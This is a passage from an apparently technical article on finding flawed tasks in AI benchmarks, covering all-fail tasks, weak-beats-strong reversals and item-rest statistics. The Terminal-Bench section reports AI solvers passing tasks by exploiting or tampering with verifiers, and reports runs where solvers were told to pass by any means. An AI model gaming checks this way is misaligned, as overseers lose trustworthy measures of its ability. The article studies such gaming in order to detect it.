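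Still, 82 tasks are enough to explain a plateau. If honest solvers could pass none of them, scores would stop at 83.6%, just above the best score at the time. Actual scores could go higher, because GPT-5.2 passed some of the nearly impossible tasks, apparently with help from its training data. The audit also shows the risk of deleting often-failed tasks without reading them, which would have removed about 56 tasks in which the engineers found no serious flaw.

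OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. In that audit, an automated filter analyzed the solvers' attempts along with the instructions and tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Engineers judged 249 of the flagged tasks (87%) broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 (70%). These percentages don't measure how reliably failure alone indicates a broken task, because the filter could also detect flaws directly in the tests.

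A smaller audit comes closer to testing the all-fail signal. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) examined EDIT-Bench, a set of 108 problems in which a model must change existing code according to a developer's instruction. The instructions come from real use of a programming extension, and five programmers wrote the tests. In the benchmark's published results, 15 problems went unsolved by all 40 models. For each of these, one of the two auditors compared the instruction and tests with the outputs of the 12 best models to work out why the tests had rejected those outputs. The audit attributed 11 of the 15 failures to the benchmark and four to the models.

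Two of the 11 had faults that no solver could have overcome. In Problem 39, the test program tried to load some missing software libraries before replacing them with stand-ins, so it crashed before checking anything. In Problem 83, the test environment never copied a required file into the right folder. Problem 30's test expected a program to accept 5 as the sum 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², which is 7, and seven of the 12 models failed because they correctly rejected 5.

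The auditor found other flaws only by comparing the solvers' outputs with the instructions. Problem 53 requires error logging, but its test searches the source code for one exact string, so it rejected a model that used a method Python's documentation recommends. The instruction for Problem 32 is in Chinese and uses a word that can mean either "function", in the programming sense, or "functionality". All 12 models added the functionality to an existing loop, but the tests required a new function. When a dozen solvers interpret an instruction the same way and the verifier checks for something else, it is reasonable to suspect the instruction.

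But solvers can also agree because they share a weakness. Problem 24 required code that could do other work while waiting for a website to reply. Ten of the 12 models added the keywords for this style of programming but kept the old command that stops everything until the reply arrives. The auditor judged the tests fair. In another fair problem, the best model fixed 83 of 84 style violations and got the other one wrong.

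The split between 11 benchmark faults and four model failures depends on one auditor's judgement, and the paper describes only eight of the 11 faults individually. The auditor also called the instruction in one of the four model failures vague, so another reader might have divided the problems differently. Several of the benchmark faults are nevertheless indisputable.

EDIT-Bench is close to the first worked case. Its 11 faulty problems make up 10% of the benchmark. If we count the 93 problems that at least one model solved as sound, only four of the 97 sound problems, or about 4%, went unsolved. EDIT-Bench also had no released reference solutions or published evidence that its tests fail on the original code and pass on a correct edit. No known check removed the most obvious faults before the 40 models ran, so it makes sense that 73% of the all-fail problems are faulty.

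Unanimous failure is even stronger evidence of a flaw when the solver only has to choose between two answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers to 20,986 multiple-choice items from 108 general-purpose models and six reward models, which developers train to score responses. Their main aim was to test a statistical method for finding wrong answer keys. Before applying it, they set aside and read the 27 items on which all the general-purpose models had disagreed with the key. They judged 22 of the keys to be wrong and the other five to be matters of taste.

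All 27 items come from benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise the better response to a prompt, and 25 of the items offer only two responses. When a panel of models can't solve a programming task, it will usually produce no passes, because there are so many ways to fail. When the models can't solve a two-choice item, they will guess, and about half the guesses will match the key, so if every model misses, something must be leading them all to the other response. Land and Bikel had also excluded models whose right and wrong answers matched another model's too closely, which makes it less likely that the agreement comes from copies of one model making the same mistake.

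Some of the 22 verdicts are open to dispute, however. Most of the items come from RM-Bench, whose hardest pairs test whether a judge prefers style to substance by setting a short correct response against a long, well-formatted one with a planted error. The short response is often too short to be useful. One key is hard to defend because the prompt asks for a recipe and the key ranks a single sentence describing the dish above a full recipe with quantities. But in four of the 22 cases, Land and Bikel themselves note a mistake in the response they considered better, such as a wrong label on a mathematical constant. Another four are versions of one arithmetic problem, in which the response the key ranks higher miscopies the expression but still reaches the correct answer. A reader who cares most about factual accuracy, or about the final answer, could agree with the key in some of these cases.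 The models and the auditors may have reached the same verdicts just because both favor detailed responses.

Unanimous failures are also very rare. They made up only 27 of 20,986 items, about one in 780, so an auditor who looked only at them would find very few of a multiple-choice benchmark's errors.

### Audits that found mostly hard tasks

Terminal-Bench 3 is near the other end of the scale. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied a frozen archive of the benchmark's production, with 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. The runs include 21,219 ordinary attempts, 1,605 reference solutions, 1,309 empty solutions and 4,668 attempts in which the team told a solver to pass by any means it could find. The study counts a pass as honest only if it comes from an ordinary attempt, and 125 of the 639 tasks (20%) had no honest pass.

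The team put these 125 tasks through a series of checks and gave each task the first label that applied:

| Order | Label | Condition | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken reference solution | The author's solution fails the verifier | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure-limited | At least half of the ordinary failures come from infrastructure | 8 |
| 3 | Passable only by exploit | Saved evidence shows a working way around the verifier | 4 |
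| 4 | Certified unsolved | At least one run of the reference solution exists, and all such runs passed | 78 |
| 5 | Uncertified | None of the above | 21 |

The order affects the counts, because a task with both a broken reference solution and frequent crashes appears only in the first row. The third label requires a surviving file or change that defeats the check, and the team must be able to confirm this without relying on the verifier's verdict. A suspicious score is not enough, nor is tampering that the solver later undid.

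A pass rate of zero can have very different causes. Solvers failed the task `iron-codex` 33 times, but its reference solution passes, and the median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output, so the solvers were clearly working. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any real work began.

In the study, 47 of the 125 tasks lack support for genuine hardness, but only 26 of them (21% of the 125) have one of the first three labels, which rest on evidence of a fault. The other 21 are uncertified, with no evidence either way. Judging from the study's other counts, the archive holds no passing run of the reference solution for any of these 21. If all 21 turned out to be faulty, the share of faulty tasks would rise to 38%. It could be higher still if some of the 78 certified tasks have flaws that the checks can't detect.

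The certification is fairly weak by design. For 53 of the 78 tasks, it rests on a single run of the reference solution. The team also warns that an ordinary solver may have spent its attempts trying to install software and never reached the difficult part of the task. Such a task can be certified as unsolved even though the solver's failures reveal nothing about the ability it was meant to test.

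The labels seem reasonably stable. Moving the threshold for infrastructure failures changed the status of one to three tasks. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed attempts, but its majority verdict agreed with hand labels on only 41 of the 53. Domain experts did not review every task again.

Infrastructure faults can also depend on who runs the benchmark, so a task that every solver fails in one laboratory may be passable in another. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports the research organisation's own evaluations on only 484 of the 500 tasks, those it has validated on its own infrastructure.

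The most favourable result for all-fail tasks comes from *ProbeAgent*, a system that builds new tasks to find out why a solver fails. As noted earlier, all nine all-fail environments that the team re-ran accepted their reference solutions. That outcome was likely, partly because the system produces hard tasks on purpose, starting from benchmark tasks that the solver under study has already failed. In a pilot set, ten of the 20 environments were all-fail. The system also admits an environment only if its reference solution passes and an empty attempt fails, so all nine had already passed the same check. The second run mainly showed that the first result was repeatable, and nine successes are still compatible with reference solutions failing in up to 28% of such environments.

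The rest of the admission process shows how much a reference run can miss. The team recorded 1,451 rounds of building and checking tasks and rejected 349 of them based on the reference and empty runs. A language model then compared the instruction with the verifier and rejected 638 (58%) of the remaining rounds. Many of these rejections were for shortcuts, which produce false passes and would not make a task all-fail. But the model also found unstated requirements in 255 rounds, missing rules that the solver needed in 220, and instructions that nobody could follow as written in 92. A round could have several of these faults, and the model may sometimes have been wrong.

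Some flaws still got through. In the hand check described earlier, six of the 20 randomly chosen environments had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. At that rate, two or three of the nine all-fail environments would have such a defect, and their reference solutions could still pass.

### What each check settles

A passing reference solution shows that the verifier can be satisfied but, as pylint-4551 illustrates, not that the instruction contains what a solver needs to know. The eight benchmark faults that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur describe give a rough idea of how much this check would catch. Running a correct reference solution would probably have exposed four of them: the crashing test program, the missing file and two problems whose tests contained arithmetic errors. The author's solution would probably have passed despite the other four, which include the search for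 one exact string, the ambiguous Chinese word, tests that work with only one style of implementation and tests that require something the instruction never mentions.

Suppose that a reference run exposes half of the broken tasks in the worked example, and that every sound task passes it. On the easy set, 35 broken all-fail tasks remain beside 45 sound ones, so the chance that a remaining task is broken falls from 61% to 44%. On the hard set, it falls from 13% to 7%. The check is well worth running on both sets, but a remaining task on the easy set is still almost as likely to be broken as sound, so someone has to read it.

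A failing reference solution also doesn't prove that a task is unsolvable. The solution may be out of date while the instruction and verifier are fine, so a solver could still pass. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend repairing the reference solution, the verifier or whatever else is broken in the task before drawing any conclusion from its zero pass rate.

An auditor can also ask a competent person who has not seen the tests or the reference solution to solve the task using only the instruction and the environment, then run the verifier on the result. If the solution passes, the task is solvable, the instruction was sufficient for at least one person, and the verifier accepts a solution that the verifier's author did not write. If it fails, the auditor examines why. On pylint-4551, the import error would probably reveal the flaw immediately.

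One independent pass does not prove that the verifier accepts every valid solution. The person may happen to choose the approach that the tests were written for, especially if they know the project's conventions. They should also not remember the original code change. The larger problem is time, since an expert may need several days to solve a task that every current model fails. On a large set, it makes sense to save this check for tasks that have passed the quicker ones and still look doubtful.

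Giving the solvers hints is an alternative that takes less work. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose choosing the hints in advance and adding them one at a time, while keeping the model, scaffold, budget and everything else the same. If a solver succeeds after a small hint, it may only have been missing some context. If it needs extensive guidance, the task is more likely to be hard. For pylint-4551, the first hint could be the name of the function. A solver that passes as soon as it has that name was already able to fix the diagrams. The team has not run this experiment, and the result would need interpretation because a short hint can also give away the one difficult idea in a sound task.

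Sometimes a newer model passes a task that every earlier model failed. A legitimate pass shows that the task is solvable, with no extra work by the auditor. But the model may have taken a shortcut, as with the four Terminal-Bench tasks that solvers could pass only by exploiting the verifier. Or it may have used information that the instruction omits, as GPT-5.2 did when it recalled the unstated parameter in django-14725. That pass showed only that the verifier would accept a solution with the right parameter, which the reference solution had already shown, and not that someone could work out the parameter from the instruction.

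The auditor therefore has to read the first passing attempt before removing the flag. An unusually short pass can be a sign of cheating. For each Terminal-Bench task with at least one honest pass, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at the pass with the fewest output tokens. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that solvers rarely passed and 12,388 for easier ones. The two groups overlap a good deal, and some models write more than others, so a short pass does not prove cheating. But if failed attempts at a task have used hundreds of thousands of tokens and a new model then passes it in a few thousand, the auditor should find out where the answer came from.

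## Tasks that weaker solvers pass and stronger ones fail

Reversals are suspicious because most benchmarks treat ability as a single scale. Anyone who reports a single average score assumes that a solver with a higher average is better at whatever the benchmark tests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if the number of passes captures everything the results can reveal about a solver's ability, a stronger solver must have a better chance than a weaker one of passing each task. A task that a weak solver usually passes and a strong one never does breaks this rule, so it may be testing something else, or its verdicts may be wrong.

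Real benchmarks mix several skills, so the rule holds only roughly. Truong and colleagues calculate that results on different tasks should still correlate positively if every skill helps wherever it matters and solvers with more of one skill tend to have more of the others. But a weaker solver can pass a sound task that a stronger one fails if the weaker one happens to have the skill the task needs. A reversal is therefore much stronger evidence of a flawed task when several weak solvers pass and several strong ones fail.

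"Stronger" here means better at the benchmark being audited. A model that writes better code may have no advantage on a test of safe behaviour, so an auditor should rank the solvers by their scores on that benchmark.

### What causes a reversal

Wrong answer keys cause some of the clearest reversals. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 20 times on each question of six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks below, each model scored at least as well as the next smaller one. The table gives the number of passes out of 20.

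| Question | Answer in the key | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports stapled in a day (GSM8K) | 360 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest cocoa producer in Africa (TriviaQA) | Ghana | 19 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volume of unused hydrogen (GPQA) | One of two options that both read "200 mL" | 19 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The stapling question comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM, so he staples 1,800 in those 15 hours. The answer key has 360 because whoever wrote it misread 11 PM as 11 AM. The three largest models answered 1,800 every time and were marked wrong, while the 1.7B model gave 360 in 19 of its 20 responses. Similarly, on the cocoa question, the three largest models always named Côte d'Ivoire, which ranks first in an industry presentation for both 2006–07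 and 2016–17.

A weak solver can also match a flawed answer key by guessing. In the hydrogen question, two options are identical and the verifier accepts only one of them, so a solver that works out the right volume still has to guess which copy to pick. Truong and colleagues describe a Thai exam question in which software misread the scanned page and turned the correct option, "7 nouns", into "3 nouns". A solver that counts correctly won't find its answer among the options, but a guesser may still pick the one marked correct.

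Some verifiers reject correct answers because of their format. In another GSM8K item, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the solver has to give the total in dollars, which is $7. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question writes prices with two decimals. The program also takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it can mark a fuller reply wrong. If a solver ended with "He paid $7 for all 24 items", the program would take 24 as the answer.

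Truong and colleagues report which notation failed but not which models used it, so the popsicle item shows how a reversal can arise but doesn't prove that strong models did worse on it. An auditor could find out by converting the stored answers to numbers and regrading them. Such small faults matter most on a benchmark that models have nearly solved. After an earlier team revised GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

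A solver can also pass because it misunderstood the instruction. AIR-Bench tests whether models respond safely to harmful requests. One item in its category on negative stereotypes asks, in heavy slang, for a graphic-novel character who is a South Asian "bird" (a woman), works as a tech entrepreneur, and schemes her way up the corporate ladder. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better, presumably because a story about a scheming bird doesn't stereotype any group of people. A model that understood the request could fail by writing what the user wanted.

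The verifier was wrong to reject "$7.00", but it may have been right to reject a stereotyped character in the AIR-Bench item. That item's passes are misleading, because the models that wrote about birds did not have to make the choice it was supposed to test. An auditor who read only the strong solvers' failures might conclude that the item works.

Shortcuts cause reversals when only some solvers take them. Truong and colleagues found that many models prefer "All of the above" whenever it is an option in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. That option is usually correct outside econometrics, so models do unusually well on some of the harder questions. Leakage to a weaker solver has a similar effect.

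Refusals and scaffolds can lower a strong solver's pass rate even when the tasks are sound. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on controlling simulated robots. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 24% of the tests in Google's own scaffold and 29% in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Google's scaffold ends the session when a content filter blocks a reply, which may explain part of the gap. The scaffold can also change how solvers rank. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest solver at 34% in Codex, but it solved 22% in Claude Code, where Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25%.

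Stronger solvers can also fail a sound question because it has a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which planet is the hottest and offers Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. A solver that guesses at random will pick Venus, the correct answer, about a quarter of the time. One that relies only on Mercury being closest to the Sun will always pick Mercury and score zero. One that also accounts for Venus's thick atmosphere will always be right. As ability increases, the pass rate falls and then rises. If the panel has no solvers of the third kind, the auditor sees only the fall, which looks the same as the effect of a wrong answer key.

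A solver that is weaker overall may be better at one kind of work. Gemini 4 Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on the robot tasks that involve transporting objects, although it solved far fewer tests in total.

The table lists what to look for in the two groups' attempts.

| Cause | Strong solvers' failures | Weak solvers' passes | Is the task flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The same answer each time, different from the key | The key's own mistake, or lucky guesses | Yes |
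| Fussy verifier | Correct content in an unexpected form | Short answers in the expected form | Yes |
| Unclear instruction | Attempts at the intended task | Attempts at an easier task | Yes |
| Shortcut | Honest but unsuccessful work | Little sign of the required work | Usually |
| Refusal or scaffold fault | No real attempt, or an early stop | Ordinary solutions | Not necessarily |
| Tempting wrong answer | The same plausible error each time | Guesses, with about as many hits as chance predicts | No |
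| Specialised skill | Real errors | Valid solutions, and success on similar tasks | No |
| Luck | Some passes once the auditor repeats the attempts | Some failures on repetition | No |

Strong solvers can agree on an answer that differs from the key because the key is wrong or because they all made the same tempting mistake. To tell which, someone has to work out the correct answer independently.

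### How often luck produces a reversal

Suppose a strong solver passes a sound task 60% of the time, a weak solver passes it 30% of the time, and each makes four independent attempts. The strong solver fails all four with probability 0.4^4, or 2.6%. The weak solver passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Both happen on about 1.9% of such tasks, so in a benchmark of 500, the weak solver will pass about ten tasks that the strong solver fails, even if no task is flawed.

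The table compares this strict rule with a looser one that flags a task whenever the weak solver has more passes than the strong one. With two strong solvers, the rule must hold against both, and the calculation assumes their results are independent.

| Panel | Strong solver never passes, weak solver passes at least once | Weak solver records more passes |
|---|---|---|
| One strong solver, 4 attempts each | 1.9% (10 in 500) | 10.5% (52 in 500) |
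| One strong solver, 8 attempts each | 0.06% (0.3 in 500) | 6.6% (33 in 500) |
| Two strong solvers, 4 attempts each | 0.05% (0.2 in 500) | 3.6% (18 in 500) |
| Two strong solvers, 8 attempts each | under 0.001% | 1.8% (9 in 500) |

Under the strict rule, four more attempts by the same strong solver reduce lucky reversals about as much as four attempts by a second strong solver. A second solver from another model family is still the better choice, but its failures won't be fully independent of the first solver's, so the real benefit is smaller than in the table.

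After the first four attempts at each task, the strong solver can make four more at only the ten or so tasks that show a reversal. This takes about 40 attempts, compared with 2,000 for repeating every task. If a task is sound and the strong solver's pass rate on it is 60%, the solver will fail all four new attempts only 2.6% of the time.

Harder tasks need more attempts per solver. If the strong solver's true pass rate is 20% and the weak solver's is 10%, the strong solver fails all four attempts 41% of the time, and the strict rule flags 14% of sound tasks, or about 70 in 500. With sixteen attempts per solver, it flags about 11 in 500. A reversal is therefore weak evidence of a flaw when the strong solver would rarely pass the task anyway.

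### Reversals and ordinary disagreement

Strong solvers often disagree on sound tasks, so an auditor who treats every disagreement as a reversal will have far too much to read. *Embodied First Exam* gives some idea of how the two differ. In its main setting, the agent sees only the robot's sensor data and usually cannot start again. Eight agents attempted each of 456 tests once. GPT-6 Astra solved 153, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 114 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 110, while the other five solved between 11 and 46.

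Together, the five weaker agents solved 69 tests, and the three strongest agents solved 65 of those between them. All three strong agents failed the other four, which are less than 1% of the full test set. Luck could easily explain four such tests, since all three agents would fail about four of the 69 if each independently had a 39% chance of failing a test that a weaker agent had solved.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 64 tests that GPT-6 Astra failed. Astra's total is clearly higher than either of theirs, so an auditor who compared solvers in pairs would count all 64 as reversals.

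Several innocent causes probably explain most of them. Wang and colleagues ran Astra again with the same setup, except that they hid the signal that tells the agent it has succeeded. Astra then passed 14% to 19% of the tests it had failed in an ordinary run, depending on the kind of step at which it had failed. At that rate, another attempt at the 303 tests it failed on the leaderboard would add about 42 to 58 passes, though not necessarily among the 64. The choice of tests may also have put Astra at a disadvantage, because the team built the set partly by removing tasks that GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same family, had solved.

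Faulty success rules are a less likely explanation. The team also ran most of the tasks in a setting where the agent could read the simulator's exact state and reset it at will. In that setting, Astra solved 92% of the tests that Claude Opus 5.5 solved and 95% of those that Gemini 4 Argon solved, compared with 59% and 66% in the main setting. Each task had the same success rule in both settings, so a widespread fault in the rules should have caused similar disagreement in both.

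Given these numbers, an auditor can define a reversal as a task that all the top solvers fail repeatedly and a clearly weaker solver passes, and flag only those tasks. The top solvers are those whose scores are clearly above the rest. The 64 disagreements are still useful, because each pass by another strong agent is some evidence that the test is solvable.

### Methods for small panels

Correlations and other statistics can find reversals across a whole response matrix, but they work best with many solvers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is more than most auditors can run on long tasks. Two other methods use fewer models.

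Hu and colleagues call their method BSDProbe. It ranks six models by their accuracy on the benchmark, collects 20 responses from each to every item, and tests whether the results are consistent with a pass rate that never falls from the weakest model to the strongest. On the stapling question, the models passed 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times, from weakest to strongest. Wherever the pass rate drops from one model to the next, the method replaces both rates with their average, and it repeats this until no drops remain. Here that gives all six models the same rate of 23%, or 28 passes in 120 responses.

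The method then measures how much worse this fit explains the counts than the models' separate pass rates do, using twice the difference in log-likelihood. This statistic is zero when the counts never fall, and 81.1 for the stapling question. To find out how large it gets by chance, Hu and colleagues simulated 200,000 sets of counts for each of 217 patterns in which the true pass rate never falls with ability. BSDProbe flags an item if a statistic at least as large as the item's occurs at most 5% of the time, even under the pattern most prone to accidental reversals. None of the simulations reached the stapling question's 81.1.

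With the Qwen3 models, the method flagged 8% of the items in MATH (competition problems), 9% in GSM8K, 32% in MMLU and 56% in GPQA (graduate-level science questions). These percentages don't measure the share of flawed items. The two smallest models scored under 30% on GPQA's four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they could outscore better models on many sound items where the better models chose a tempting wrong answer.

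The share of tasks flagged also depends on which models are in the panel. The method flagged 3.8% of GSM8K with six models from the older Qwen2.5 family and 28% with models from several families. The first figure is below the 5% that chance alone could produce. In the mixed panel, the four best models all scored between 92.0% and 94.5% on GSM8K, so their ranking was close to arbitrary, and ordinary disagreement between them could look like a weaker model passing a task that a stronger one fails.

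Hu and colleagues checked whether the flags were repeatable. With 15 responses per model instead of 20, the decision to flag or not stayed the same for 90% to 98% of items, depending on the benchmark. With five responses, agreement was 65% on GPQA and 94% on GSM8K. A rule that never flagged anything would have agreed on 91% of the GSM8K items, so the 94% is only a small improvement.

The paper does not measure precision. It presents one flagged item from each of the six benchmarks, and all six have a recognisable fault, but they were chosen as illustrations. A rule that flags an item only when every strong solver fails would have missed the one from MATH. The software that prepared the questions had taken an intermediate result, 12, as the key, when the original solution gives 6. The 32B model answered 6 all 20 times and failed, while the other five models, including the one with the best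 overall score, passed at least 17 times each.

Collecting twenty responses per item is affordable for short questions but rarely for agent tasks. Wang and colleagues estimate that one attempt by GPT-6 Astra in their main setting costs $27.10 on average. Twenty attempts at each of the 456 tests would cost about $247,000 for that agent alone.

*Embodied-BenchForge*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a system that generates benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents. The system screens its question-answering items using responses from 11 models. It fits an item response model to estimate each item's slope, the rate at which the odds of passing rise with ability. A slope of 0.7 means the odds roughly double with each standard deviation of ability. The system sends an item to review if its slope is negative or if passing it correlates with lower scores on the rest of the benchmark.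 The estimated slopes ranged from −2.60 to 2.62. On the item with the lowest slope, the odds of passing fell about thirteenfold per standard deviation.

With only 11 models, a single negative slope means little. If an item is so hard that every model guesses, its slope will be negative about half the time. Jiang and colleagues used a bootstrap to test the stability of their results. They drew 11 models at random with replacement 1,000 times, refitting the slopes each time and recording the share of items with a slope of at least 0.7. Across six benchmarks, the original share was 42.5%, and the 95% interval ran from 31.3% to 43.7%. The original share is near the top of the interval, perhaps because a resample contains only about seven different models on average. Jiang and colleagues mark some figures in this analysis as unverified estimates.

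This bootstrap tests the share of items that separate strong models from weak ones, not whether any particular item is really reversed. An auditor could adapt it by recording the sign of each item's slope in every resample and reviewing only the items whose slope is almost always negative. Jiang and colleagues also compared the slopes with a simpler measure, the average score of the top three models minus that of the bottom three, and the two ranked items similarly. But both measures use the same responses, so their agreement isn't evidence that the flagged items are flawed. The paper does not report how many reversed items reviewers found faulty.

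The study's detailed results suggest looking for reversals in whole categories as well as single items. On image-level aspect geometry, a category of questions about aerial images, the small Qwen3.5-2B scored 80% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22%, although Opus was far stronger overall. A gap that wide across a whole category is unlikely to be luck. The small model may have an answering pattern that happens to match most of the answer keys, it may be better at these questions, or the scoring may be faulty. The system generates its items from templates, so one mistake in a template could affect many items. An auditor should therefore check the template before reading the items one by one.

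## Ranking suspicious tasks by statistics across many models

When dozens of models have attempted the same tasks, an auditor can measure how well each task's results fit the results on the other tasks, then read the worst-fitting tasks first. One attempt per model is often enough, because luck in single attempts partly cancels out across many models. The statistics come from psychometrics, the study of how to test people. Psychometricians call a single question or task an "item", a word that appears in the names of several of these statistics.

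### Item-rest correlation

The simplest statistic is the item-rest correlation. To compute it for a task, the auditor counts how many of the other tasks each model passes, which is the model's rest score, and then correlates the rest scores with the models' results on the task (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The correlation should be positive if better models are more likely to pass the task.

Suppose six models have rest scores of 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and only the three lowest-scoring models pass the task. The mean rest score is 5.17 and the mean result is 0.5.

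| Rest score | Difference from 5.17 | Result | Difference from 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.17 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.58 |
| 3 | −2.17 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.08 |
| 4 | −1.17 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.42 |
| 7 | 1.83 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.92 |
| 9 | 3.83 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.92 |

The products add up to −6.5, and the squared differences add up to 34.83 for the rest scores and 1.5 for the results. The correlation is −6.5 / √(34.83 × 1.5), or about −0.90. If the top three models had passed instead, it would be +0.90.

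The rest score excludes the task being examined because a pass on that task would otherwise raise the score it is compared with. Including the task in this example would weaken the correlation to −0.85. The difference is negligible on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

A task's correlation is undefined if every model passes or every model fails, because the results don't vary and the formula divides by zero. Correlations therefore can't rank all-fail tasks, and an auditor has to list those separately. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every general-purpose model had given the same answer. Most were items that every model got right, but they also included the 27 that every model got wrong, most of which had wrong answer keys.

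A value of −0.90 can easily arise by chance with six models. There are only 20 ways to choose which three pass, so if passing had nothing to do with ability, the three weakest models would be the ones to pass 5% of the time. Sound tasks that correlate only weakly with ability are a bigger problem. If a task's true correlation with ability is 0.2, the measured value will be negative roughly a third of the time with six models, 20% of the time with 20 models and 4% of the time with 80. In a benchmark with a thousand such tasks, flagging every negative value would produce more than 300 false alarms with six models and about 40 with 80.

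### Why a negative correlation is suspicious

Truong and colleagues' reasoning about reversals also applies to correlations. They assume that the number of tasks a model passes, and so the average score that most benchmarks report, is a sufficient statistic, meaning that knowing which tasks the model passed adds no information about its ability.

Two models can have the same number of passes and differ only in that one passed task A and failed task B, while the other did the reverse. Under this assumption, the relative probability of these two patterns must be the same at every level of ability. Otherwise, one pattern would be evidence of greater ability that the pass count leaves out. The relative probability is the odds of passing A divided by the odds of passing B, where odds are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. So if a strong model has four times a weak model's odds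 on A, it must also have four times the odds on B and on every other task. This is the Rasch model, in which the log of the odds equals the model's ability minus the task's difficulty.

For example, suppose a weak model passes A 50% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a strong model passes A 80% of the time. The strong model's odds on A are four times higher, so its odds on B must also be four times higher, which gives a 50% pass rate. In a panel with equal numbers of each model, the average pass rates are 65% on A and 35% on B. If the tasks were unrelated, a random model would pass both 22.75% of the time. The actual rate is 25%, because strong models are more likely to pass each task. If B is a two-option question with the wrong key, its pass rates flip to 80% for weak models and 50% for strong ones. The average is then 65% on both tasks, but a random model passes both 40% of the time,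 below the 42.25% expected for unrelated tasks, so the correlation is negative.

The sign of the correlation follows if every task becomes easier as ability rises and a model's results on different tasks are independent once its ability is fixed. These assumptions are weaker than the Rasch model, which few benchmarks would satisfy exactly. They also don't require the average score to be a sufficient statistic, and reporting an average does not make it one.

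Truong and colleagues use three signals based on this reasoning:

- The mean tetrachoric correlation treats each pass or fail as a hidden continuous score that fell above or below a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two tasks correlate. Suppose 30 of 80 models pass both tasks, 30 fail both, and ten pass only one in each direction. The ordinary correlation between the results is 0.50 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.71. Averaging a task's correlations with all the others gives its score.
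- The scalability coefficient adds up a task's covariances with all the other tasks and divides by the amount of variation that chance would produce. Scores below zero are suspicious.
- The item-total correlation is the item-rest correlation with the task left in the score.

The three signals have different weaknesses. The tetrachoric estimate becomes unstable if one of the four pass/fail combinations for a pair of tasks never occurs, such as when no model passes the harder task and fails the easier one. The item-total correlation can't get close to 1 when nearly all models pass or nearly all fail, so a sound but very hard task can look mediocre. An earlier team had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as ambiguous or as having the wrong answer key. On this dataset, all three signals found flawed questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement. The three signals flagged different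 questions, and none found every flaw.

### Results on nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by mean tetrachoric correlation and had people with relevant expertise review the 50 most suspicious in each. The model results came from HELM, a public Stanford leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Share of questions in the top 50 | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
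| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | 5% | Psychologist specialising in mathematics tests |
| MMLU high school maths | 79 | 271 | 18% | The same psychologist |
| AIR-Bench | 41 | 5,693 | 1% | One of the benchmark's authors |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | 9% | Native Thai speaker |
| MedQA | 91 | 998 | 5% | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | 20% | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | 19% | The same two professionals |
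| OpenBookQA | 91 | 500 | 10% | Checks against public sources such as Wikipedia |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | 9% | Checks against public sources such as Wikipedia |

The widely quoted 84% precision, or 42 flawed questions out of 50, is the best of the nine results, not the average. Stanford HAI's article *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports it as the precision across all nine, but an auditor planning a review should not expect precision that high. The signal's usefulness varies with the benchmark. In a later comparison of statistics, described below, a random flawed question ranked above a random sound one 87% of the time on GSM8K but only 77% of the time on the high school maths questions.

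Precision in the top 50 also depends on how many questions are flawed. If a tenth of the 252 clinical questions were flawed, even a perfect ranking could place only about 25 flawed questions in the top 50, a precision of about 50%. On AIR-Bench, a perfect ranking could reach 100% and still leave hundreds of flawed questions unreviewed.

Precision is hard to interpret without the rate of flaws in unflagged questions. Truong and colleagues provide a rough estimate for GSM8K. While testing a model as a first-pass reviewer, they had people inspect the first 100 questions, and about 30 were flawed. Nearly all of these were grading faults, which the earlier team's labels did not cover. At that rate, a reviewer who picked 50 GSM8K questions at random would find about 15 flawed ones. A ranking with 60% precision in its top 50 would find 30, which is a useful improvement but only double the random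 yield.

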